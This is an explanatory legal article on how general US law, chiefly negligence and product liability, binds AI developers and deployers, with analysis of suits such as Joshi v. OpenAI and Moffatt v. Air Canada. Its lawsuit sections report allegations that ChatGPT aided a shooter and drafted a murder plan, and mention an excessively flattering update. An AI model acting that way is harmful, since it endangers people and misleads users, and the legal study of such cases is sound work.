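# How Existing Laws Bind AI Model Releases Without AI-Specific Statutes

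## What counts as existing law and what counts as a model release

A company releases an AI model when it makes the model available to people outside the company, whether through an app, through a programming interface that other firms build on, or by posting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Companies were doing all of this before American or European rules for advanced AI took effect. California's SB 53 was signed on September 29, 2025, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2 of that year (Kwon and Casper 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was vetoed in 2024. So at the end of 2024, developers, meaning the companies that train models, were governed almost entirely by older law. That law included tort (suits by injured people), consumer protection,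 safety rules for sectors such as medicine and vehicles, data protection and export controls. Copyright also bound developers, but it falls outside the subject here because it protects the owners of works rather than anyone's safety.

An AI-specific statute such as SB 53 binds a company because it built an AI model. Negligence law, which is older, binds any company whose carelessness hurts somebody, including one that makes ladders. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this older kind of law "generally applicable" and describes it as aimed at particular harms, whatever technology causes them.

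The distinction matters because Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. According to the Cato Institute, the moratorium proposals of 2025 reached only state laws whose "primary purpose" was to regulate AI. A House draft of June 2026, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". An ordinary negligence suit would probably survive either text. Older statutes with new provisions about algorithms are harder to classify. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) mentions a 2024 Illinois law that made certain uses of predictive analytics in credit scoring an unlawful practice under the state's general consumer statute. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress should clarify how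 a moratorium would treat such updates.

### The 2023 joint statement and "no AI exemption"

The April 2023 *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* states that existing legal authorities cover automated systems just as they cover other practices. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues issued it as heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

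The line that people remember from that day, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books", comes from Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. It appears in the FTC's press release but not in the statement itself. The Cato Institute credits it to Rohit Chopra, then director of the CFPB, but he made a narrower claim. In *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, he said that the nation's civil rights laws contain no exemption for new technologies that discriminate unlawfully. Civil rights law governs how businesses treat people who want a job, a loan or a flat. It does not address a chatbot that helps someone write malware, so Khan's claim covers cases that Chopra's does not.

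The April 2023 statement did not change the law. Its closing note disclaims any new rights or obligations and adds that the document is not enforceable. It did show companies how four enforcers read their own statutes and which excuses would fail. For example, a lender could not defend an unexplained refusal of credit by claiming that its model was too complex to explain. Courts would still interpret the statutes independently. In April 2024, nine agencies and departments issued a longer version with the same disclaimer, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which was still the federal position at the end of that year.

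The next administration then withdrew much of the related guidance, but the underlying statutes did not change. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website on January 27, 2025, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). The consumer-law group NCLC (2025) counted 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew in May, including two circulars on how lenders must explain credit denials based on algorithms. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) reminded employers that the federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability still applied to their AI tools.

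The CFPB's withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), rests partly on the same point, that guidance is generally non-binding. In it, the bureau also announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require and would give low priority to pursuing firms that departed from the old guidance. A lender's duties were therefore the same in June 2025 as in April, but a federal investigation over them had become less likely.

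### Five points at which law can attach

A model passes through several hands, and what the law can do depends a good deal on who holds it at the time.

Law can intervene while a model is still being trained. Chopra and colleagues noted that the FTC had required firms to destroy algorithms trained on data the firms should never have collected. This remedy is severe for a developer, and it can come before anyone outside the firm has used the model. However, it depends on where the data came from rather than on what the finished model can do.

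Internal use, which Kwon and Casper define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, is not a release. It may be riskier than a release in some respects, since the same paper describes companies running "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, for their own research. Consumer law hardly applies because there is no customer to mislead, though an outsider injured by an internal system could presumably sue. Kwon and Casper attribute the gap to assumptions that AI rules inherited from product regulation, chiefly that risk comes from outside use and that obligations begin when a product enters the market. The EU's AI-specific statute, the AI Act, may cover more internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the Act's wording on systems "put into service" for a developer's "own use" can reasonably cover internal deployment, while *Internal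 Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers whether and how far the Act covers it to be one of the most challenging questions about the Act.

A model is first truly released when its developer offers hosted access, which keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets people use it through an app or a programming interface. Publishing the weights goes further, because anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without the developer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the features that distinguish them carry over fairly directly to law. A developer that hosts a model can revoke access, watch for risky behaviour and limit how fast anyone uses it. Once people have downloaded a model, misuse is difficult to track and users can more easily disable its content filters. Developers also don't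 always control when the weights become public. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker, Stability AI, opened hosted access as the first step of a staged release.

A court order to fix or withdraw a model is much less effective when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Users of a hosted model lose the old version when the developer complies, but existing copies of an open-weight model keep running.

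The deployer, finally, is the company that uses a model, its own or another's, in a product or a decision. Much of the general law binds this company first. *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, from the trade group ACT | The App Association, explains that an employer that lets software screen applicants remains responsible for unlawful screening. The group sees the developer as liable for its own conduct, such as deception, negligent design or a failure to disclose how customers should use the tool. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives an example in which these points coincide. DreamStudio, a web application, ran on Stability AI's hosted service and contained Stable Diffusion, which the company also offered for direct download. Three people could get the same harmful image from the same model, one through the product, one through the hosted service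 and one on a private copy, and the law might treat each case differently.

### Duties before release and liability after harm

Some laws require a company to act before it releases a product. Drug makers must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing, and nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site. Kwon and Casper contrast both industries with AI. Software that diagnoses disease can also require FDA review before sale. A company that skips a step required before release breaks the law even if no one ever gets hurt.

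Liability after harm doesn't require anyone to check a product in advance. If the product injures or misleads someone, the company may have to pay or change its conduct, which gives it a financial reason to test beforehand. This incentive is stronger when victims notice the harm, can trace it to the model, and can afford to sue. It weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could ever pay, because any damage beyond that point adds nothing to the company's loss.

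Brennen and colleagues find that state consumer protection statutes are typically reactive, in that they do not require audits, impact assessments or disclosure of data sets, and enforcement may have to wait until harm has occurred. For example, they report that neither federal nor state law requires an insurer to test an AI model for accuracy before using it to set prices or decide claims.

The boundary is not perfectly clear. The agencies' 2023 joint statement cited an FTC warning that a company may violate the FTC Act if it deploys AI before taking steps to assess and reduce the risks. Read literally, the warning is close to a duty to test. But it specifies no test or passing standard and requires no filing, so a company would learn what counted as adequate only after the FTC had decided to bring a case.

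It also matters who can bring a claim. Agencies and state attorneys general can investigate before they sue, but they choose their cases, and their priorities change with elections. Lawsuits by injured people are slower and depend on lawyers expecting to be paid, but they do not stop when an administration loses interest. Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* points out that workers and applicants could still sue over an employer's AI after the federal guidance was gone, and had done so. NCLC explains that private lawyers can still use the CFPB's withdrawn interpretations in consumer litigation. Some statutes do not allow private suits. For example, only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, though many state versions let consumers sue.

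Press coverage of AI lawsuits often treats outcomes with very different legal weight as equivalent. Early in a case, the defendant usually files a motion to dismiss, which the judge decides by assuming that everything the plaintiff alleges is true. If the motion fails, the plaintiff can continue and gather evidence, but nobody has yet found that the model caused anything. A verdict is a jury's decision, after a trial, about what happened. It binds the parties, but only a later appeals court ruling on the legal questions would bind other courts. A settlement is a contract to end the dispute, normally with no admission of fault and no decision on the law, even if the company pays an enormous sum or agrees to redesign its product. A settlement with a regulator often becomes a consent order, which the regulator can enforce only against that company.

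As late as November 2026, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* described the use of consumer protection and accountability law against AI as isolated, limited to a few jurisdictions, and not yet a meaningful influence on precedent worldwide.

### Whether general law is enough

The Cato Institute argues that the legal environment for AI is "far from the Wild West" because legislators wrote general laws around harms, and using a new technology does not excuse the person who causes one. Its examples include a notice in which FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, referred member firms back to existing rules, and the sanctions judges have imposed on lawyers for filing briefs with invented citations. The institute is as concerned about too much law as too little, and would let regulators suspend ill-fitting rules for trial periods. ACT | The App Association matches statutes to uses,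 from hiring to medical devices, and also concludes that established frameworks generally cover AI. These obligations are real, but the Cato Institute's examples concern brokers, lenders and lawyers, who all deploy or use AI, and none shows a developer that had to do something before releasing a model.

The opposing view is that general law leaves serious risks that no one has a duty to address. When Congress was weighing its moratorium, New York state legislators Gounardes and Bores warned of a "10-year regulatory vacuum" in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (2025). Taken literally, the phrase is an overstatement, since negligence and fraud law would still have applied. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) presents a more careful version, describing rules for the most advanced models as a layer on top of sector law that guards against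 harms only those models can cause. On this view, an antidiscrimination statute may deal well with a biased hiring tool but be no use against a model that helps a stranger mount a cyberattack.

Much of the disagreement arises because one side counts the many laws under which somebody could obtain a remedy, while the other counts duties to examine a dangerous model before people can use it. Brennen and colleagues, who say they are not recommending policy, fall between the two sides even on everyday harms. They find that federal law covers discrimination in hiring whether or not a machine did it, but that most states do not prohibit insurers from using innocent-looking data that stands in for a protected trait.

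*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI firms, which would require them to take reasonable precautions. The proposed duty is little evidence that existing law lacks one, because legislatures often write down what courts already require. But the proposed blocking power suggests that the negotiators did not think the government clearly had that power already.

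Bodies of law as different as negligence and export control can be compared by asking the same five questions of each: whom it binds, what triggers the duty, what the company must do before release, who enforces the rule, and what remedy follows a breach. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, binds creditors and is triggered by a decision about credit. A lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons, so it would be unwise to adopt a model whose refusals it cannot explain, but the Act does not require anyone to test or approve the model before release. Federal agencies and the rejected applicant can both enforce the Act, and the remedy is damages or a court order against the lender. The company that trained the model would not ordinarily be part of the case.

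## Negligence and the duty of reasonable care

Negligence, the part of tort law concerned with carelessness, applies to AI developers and deployers as it does to everyone else. Injured people, rather than an agency, enforce it by suing, usually for money. Negligence law doesn't require a developer to file anything or get approval before a release, but a jury may decide years later whether a reasonable company would have released that model with those safeguards.

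The plaintiff must prove four elements. The first is duty, meaning that the law required the defendant to take reasonable care towards people in the plaintiff's position. The second is breach, a failure to take that care. The third is causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was closely enough related to the danger that made the conduct careless. The fourth is damage of a kind the law compensates. Judges decide whether a duty exists, so a case that fails on duty can end on a motion to dismiss, before the plaintiff sees any of the defendant's internal documents. Breach and causation usually go to the jury.

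These elements are harder to apply to a developer than to a careless driver, because the injured person may never have used the model and somebody else's decision often comes between the model and the injury. American courts had settled very little of this by the end of 2024. In a primer for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, 2024) concluded that developers faced a real risk of liability, but that its extent was uncertain and could vary considerably by state.

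### Reasonable care as a calculation

The best-known definition of negligence comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Under Hand's test, the law requires a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L). When a precaution reduces the danger without removing it, as most do, P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

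Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The expected loss falls from $5 million a year to $1 million. Because the safeguard costs less than the $4 million it removes from the expected loss, a developer that leaves it out is careless.

Suppose a second safeguard, also costing $2 million, would remove the remaining risk. It would reduce expected harm by only $1 million, so the law would not require it. The developer could release the model with a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of disaster and, because it had taken reasonable care, would owe the victims nothing if the disaster happened.

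A claim can fail on causation even when the developer was negligent under Hand's formula. The first safeguard would have prevented four losses in five, so a victim can argue that it would probably have prevented this one. A cheaper safeguard might cost $1 million and cut the chance of a loss only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500. It reduces expected losses by about $1.7 million, so omitting it would be negligent under the formula, but it would have prevented only one loss in three. Without better evidence about the particular accident, no victim could show that this safeguard would probably have prevented the loss.

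Nobody has reliable figures for the gravest risks of a frontier model. If the true chance of the $5 billion loss were 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year and the $2 million safeguard would look excessive. Competent experts' estimates could differ by that much. The burden also includes the effect on legitimate users, since a filter that refuses questions about guns will refuse hunters' questions too. Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. Judges tell them to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the lawyers argue about what other companies did.

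### Industry custom, the NIST framework and a company's own promises

Following industry custom helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also by Hand, tug owners had lost barges in a storm that working radio receivers would have warned them about. Hand held the owners liable even though most tugs did not carry such receivers, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what is prudent.

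*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, which somewhat overstates their effect. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. An expert witness can point to steps in the framework that a developer skipped, and a jury can treat the omission as evidence of carelessness, but it can also decide that the developer had good reasons. The framework also gives only general advice to measure and manage risks, without specifying, for example, which result on a test of bioweapons knowledge should stop a release.

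An early ruling on a chatbot developer's care shows why plaintiffs need evidence of what reasonable care requires. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that Walters was embezzling from a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reported that Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him in May 2025, finding neither negligence nor actual malice. Negligence mattered because it was the minimum level of fault for the defamation claim, judged by what a reasonable publisher would do. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters offered no evidence of what that standard required or how OpenAI had fallen short, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, leading the industry would not have been a complete defense, but a plaintiff who argues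 that the whole industry is careless needs expert testimony, and Walters had none. The ruling came from a state trial court and binds no other court.

A developer's own safety policies can also be evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities by the end of 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Courts generally admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what it thought prudent, though breaking such a rule isn't automatically negligent. In Hand's terms, a published commitment to test for a danger suggests that the company knew the probability of harm (P) was not negligible and considered the burden of testing (B) manageable.

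This gives developers a reason to promise less, or to promise vaguely. The RAND primer identified an opposing incentive, which is that a developer may substantially increase its exposure to liability if it neglects industry-leading practices such as rigorous adversarial testing. When one laboratory shows that a safeguard works at tolerable expense, its competitors find it harder to call the safeguard impractical. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore suggested that people who care about safety should develop and publicise better procedures, even without a new statute.

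### Misuse by a third party: the Florida State University suit

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, faces murder charges. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that Ikner talked with ChatGPT for months, that it identified his guns from photographs and told him the Glock had no safety, and that he used it for help loading a shotgun minutes before the attack. She also alleges that any thinking person who had read all the conversations together would have foreseen the attack, and that OpenAI should have built a system that passed the conversations to a human reviewer. No court has yet tested these allegations.

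OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known about Ikner's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

The common law considerably favors OpenAI because it does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. The famous exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient threatens. A Florida appeals court refused to impose a similar duty on psychiatrists in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because violence is hard to predict. A software company knows its users less well than a psychiatrist knows a patient.

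Joshi's negligence claim, however, is broader than a failure to warn. She alleges that OpenAI designed and distributed a product that created the danger, and Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that whoever creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes care to the people inside it. The duty question therefore depends on whether OpenAI resembles a manufacturer whose product helped carry out a plan or a bystander who overheard one. The manufacturer comparison fits the decision to release a model with particular safeguards, while the bystander comparison fits the complaint that nobody called the police. A judge could allow the first theory and dismiss the second without contradiction.

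Joshi also argues that OpenAI took on a special duty through the promise in its charter to benefit "all of humanity". Tort law recognises duties that a company assumes voluntarily, but these normally arise from a specific service, such as inspecting a building, that somebody relied on or that the company performed so badly that it increased the danger. A mission statement doesn't fit this description well. If it created a duty, companies with modest public ambitions would owe less care than companies with noble ones.

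How much OpenAI had to foresee also depends on the legal theory. A design claim probably requires only that OpenAI could foresee some users seeking help with violence. OpenAI can hardly deny this, since it says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", according to Claims Journal's *Family of Florida Mass Shooting Victim Suing OpenAI* (2026). A duty to alert the police would require OpenAI to have knowledge of this particular user. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) fairly points out that most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, and that a student might ask about a campus shooting because he is afraid of one. A system sensitive enough to catch the rare attacker would also report many people who were frightened or merely curious.

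The suits over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are harder for OpenAI to answer on this point. The province told a California federal court that OpenAI's leadership had rejected an internal recommendation to notify police about conversations that staff had flagged as dangerous (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). It pleads both negligence and an unsafe product (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). If the allegation is true, OpenAI cannot say that it had no warning about the shooter and can argue only that it owed no duty. OpenAI has also contested the victims' suits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports dozens of motions to dismiss.

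Joshi also claims negligent entrustment, which traditionally covers people who lend a car or a gun to somebody they know, or ought to know, is dangerous. She argues that since OpenAI could suspend or restrict any account, letting Ikner keep using his meant continuing to supply him with ChatGPT. It is unclear whether a company "knows" what is in a conversation that is stored on its servers but that no employee has read. The theory also depends on hosted access. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to suspend or conversations to review, so a plaintiff would have to show that the developer was careless in deciding to publish the weights or in testing the model beforehand.

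Causation may be the weakest part of Joshi's case. By her own account, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner killed Chabba with the Glock, so the advice about the shotgun, which is the most striking allegation, did not directly cause the death. She has to rely on what ChatGPT told him about the Glock, on her claim that it reinforced his delusions, and on the absence of human review. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find in public sources, and Reason argues that Ikner would have managed without them. This reply is strong against a claim about information but weaker against a claim that months of sympathetic conversation hardened his intention, although that is difficult to prove about anyone. A later suit may test OpenAI's defense on different facts. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes allegations that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan"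 to kill her husband, which she could not have found in public sources.

Some of Joshi's evidence about rushed releases concerns events too late to have caused the shooting. She cites the limited outside testing of two models, but OpenAI released them the day before the shooting, so they can't have influenced the earlier months of conversation. She also cites an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, which OpenAI shipped on April 25, eight days after Chabba died. A jury might still take both as signs of how OpenAI weighed safety against speed.

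A plaintiff who proves all this may still lose because the killer chose to kill, and a crime between the carelessness and the injury can break the chain of causation. The crime does not break the chain if the risk of that same crime made the conduct careless, so a landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable for a burglary. Kierans and colleagues go further, arguing that AI companies should be held responsible for misuse of their systems, by analogy with nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. But nuclear operators work under licences and a liability statute written for them, so the example is more useful to a legislature than to a judge applying Florida's common law.

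The latest reported step is Joshi's opposition to the motion (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), and no ruling on duty had surfaced by early December 2026. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Joshi expects a defence under Section 230, the federal immunity for online platforms. On free speech, she can cite a May 2025 ruling elsewhere in Florida that let tort claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed (Akin Gump, 2025, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*).

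### Financial loss and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Negligence law compensates people for injury and property damage much more readily than for financial loss alone. Under the economic loss rule, someone who has suffered only financial harm usually cannot recover damages from a careless stranger. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak that had lost customers when thousands of residents moved away, and held that none of them could recover their lost income in negligence.

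This could exclude most of the losses caused by misuse of an AI model. Suppose that criminals use a model to disable a payment network for a week. Shops lose sales and workers lose wages, but nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so most of the victims would probably have no negligence claim against the developer, however careless it had been. The $5 billion loss in the earlier illustration gives a developer a reason to pay for safeguards only to the extent that a court would award compensation for that loss.

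An exception covers careless statements on which somebody reasonably relies, and the best-known chatbot decision of 2024 applied it. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, which another page of the site explained, did not allow claims after travel.

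In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect him to check one part of its website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

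The decision binds no court. The conversation took place in November 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it probably didn't involve a modern kind of model, but the decision's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Air Canada deployed a chatbot to answer questions about its own prices and could have checked the answers against its own policy. OpenAI, by contrast, offers a tool that people may ask about anything, and the journalist in the Walters case had seen warnings that it makes mistakes. *Moffatt* gives any business that puts a chatbot in front of customers a good reason to test it first. It gives much less support to a claim against the company that trained the model, which had made no promise to the customer and might not even know which fares its client sells.

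### Whether tort law makes frontier developers safer

A developer's limited ability to pay weakens its incentive to be careful. Suppose the developer in the earlier illustration has $500 million in assets and no insurance. Without the $2 million safeguard, it still faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the $5 billion loss, but it can lose no more than $500 million. Its expected liability is therefore $500,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving out the safeguard, even if every victim sues and wins.

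The nuclear industry has faced a similar problem since the 1950s. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the damage can exceed it. AI developers have no equivalent statute and no general duty to carry insurance against harm to strangers.

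Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most developed case for using tort law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that developers should bear the cost of the risks they impose, because they know most about those risks and can do most to reduce them. He doesn't think ordinary negligence will achieve this. A plaintiff must identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe. A developer might adopt every known precaution, release a dangerous model and still not be negligent, because courts tend to examine how a company carried out an activity, and seldom whether it should have done so at all.

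Weil proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, for training and deploying models whose risks resemble those of blasting or other abnormally dangerous activities. The developer in the illustration would then also be liable for the 1 in 5,000 risk that remains after it installs the safeguard. For disasters too large for anyone to compensate, he proposes adding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases caused by the same kind of failure. Suppose the uninsured developer's fault also causes a $10 million accident about once every ten years. The company would expect to pay $500,000 a year against an expected loss of $5 million, so its incentive to take care is $4.5 million a year too small. An extra $45 million in each smaller case would make up that shortfall.

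To make that calculation, a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and experts dispute that probability. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil recognises that parts of his scheme would change existing doctrine, and he also supports compulsory insurance. His paper is therefore a better guide to what tort law could become than to the duties developers had in 2024.

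Ramakrishnan and colleagues at RAND were more cautious. They treated existing law as a significant source of pressure on careless developers and left policymakers to consider whether to clarify or change it. A second RAND report, *Liability for Harms from AI Systems* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), also started from the position that ordinary tort law applies to AI. On either account, developers have reason to worry about liability even if no court accepts a new theory of strict liability. But because the risk is hard to estimate, companies can respond to it differently. One may test more thoroughly, while another may decide that nobody can tell it how much testing would be enough and spend the money on lawyers instead.

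Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, would replace much of this pressure with voluntary certification. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse, but not from civil rights or consumer protection claims. Ball does not dismiss tort law in general, but thinks it is unsuited to governing the transition to advanced AI.

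Several of his premises do count against a standard of reasonable care. He observes that researchers do not fully understand how the models work or how to control them, so a jury would have little settled practice to apply. He also estimates that the cost of a given capability falls about tenfold within a year. Litigation moves more slowly. In the Florida State University case, the parties were still arguing 17 months after the shooting about whether OpenAI owed a duty at all, and by then the company had replaced its models several times.

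Ball and Weil both doubt that juries can work out reasonable care for a frontier model case by case, and both want developers to do more before release than negligence law reliably makes them do. Weil would hold developers liable even when they were careful, while Ball would have a specialist body define careful conduct in advance and then protect developers that comply. Ball's proposal depends on strict certifiers, but developers would choose, and presumably pay, their own. He includes safeguards to stop certifiers from lowering their standards to win business. If those failed, people hurt by a customer's misuse of a certified model would lose their claim against its developer and get very little in return.

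## Product liability for chatbots and models

Product liability law lets an injured person sue over a defective product, and for some defects the company is liable however careful it was. This is a form of strict liability, the standard Weil wants for frontier models. American courts have applied it to consumer goods since the 1960s. It binds every business that sells or distributes the product, including the maker of a defective part. As with negligence, injured people enforce it by suing, no one has to test or approve a product before release, and people usually can't recover damages for financial loss alone.

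### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable even if its inspections were excellent. This category fits software badly because every copy of a model's weights is identical. A rough equivalent would be a faulty server that ran a chatbot without the safety filter its developer had specified. A plaintiff might also argue that a harmful answer departs from the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour, but a court would probably treat that as a complaint about the design.

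A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, so every copy has it. Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. A jury can decide without an engineer's testimony whether parents would expect an app rated for twelve-year-olds to engage a child in sexual role-play. The test works less well where people have no settled expectations. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited it to cases in which jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe the design should be. A developer could plausibly argue that in 2024 people had no everyday experience of talking to a chatbot about despair for six months.

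Under the other test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its usefulness. In many states the plaintiff must propose a reasonable alternative design, meaning a version that would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost without ruining the product. For a chatbot, this might be a version that stores no memories of a minor's conversations, or that passes a conversation to a trained person when the user talks about suicide. The comparison resembles Hand's formula, except that the jury judges the product rather than the company's conduct. The jury must also consider people whom the alternative would serve worse, such as a grieving widower whose chatbot shuts down at any mention of death.

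*Garcia*, the leading chatbot case, arose in Florida, and most of the suits against OpenAI are in California. Both states' laws are more favorable to plaintiffs than those of many other states. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test and declined to require plaintiffs to show an alternative design. California lets a plaintiff use either the consumer expectations test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which helps a family that cannot examine the model.

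It is also unclear what counts as an alternative design for a system that nobody wrote line by line. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative model picks one word over another. This is a serious obstacle for a plaintiff who argues that the weights should have been different, but it matters much less for a plaintiff who argues that the product should have had an age check.

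Developers also replace their models often, so a plaintiff may be able to point to the company's own safer version. If that version came after the injury, federal courts do not admit it as evidence of a defect. California's state courts admit it in strict liability claims, under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), but not in negligence claims.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning about a foreseeable risk. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes warns users about false facts, but it does not warn parents that a child may become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The plaintiff must show that a proper warning would have changed what happened, which is difficult if the person harmed would have clicked past it. A warning is a developer's cheapest precaution, but it generally does not excuse a design that the company could have made safer at reasonable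 cost.

### Product or service

These tests apply only to products, and at the end of 2024 it was unclear under American law whether a chatbot was one. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow, defines a product as tangible property sold or distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Service providers are normally liable only for carelessness. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes courts as traditionally hesitant to apply strict liability to software.

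Two appeals court decisions illustrate courts' hesitation to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because strict liability would discourage authors from writing, but it suggested that software might be different. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is closer to AI because it involved a statistical risk score. A New Jersey court used the score in deciding to release a man before trial, and prosecutors later accused him of killing the plaintiff's son. The Third Circuit held in a nonprecedential opinion that the scoring tool was not a product under New Jersey law.

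Lawsuits against social media companies suggested a way around the problem. In March 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim in *Jacobs v. Meta*, reasoning that Facebook, which connects its users, was more like a service than a product. That November, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was handling the federal suits over teenage addiction to social media, considered whether each feature the plaintiffs complained about was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. Under this approach, missing parental controls can be a product defect, but the message in a user's post cannot. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* notes that a jury has since applied product liability logic to the design of algorithms.

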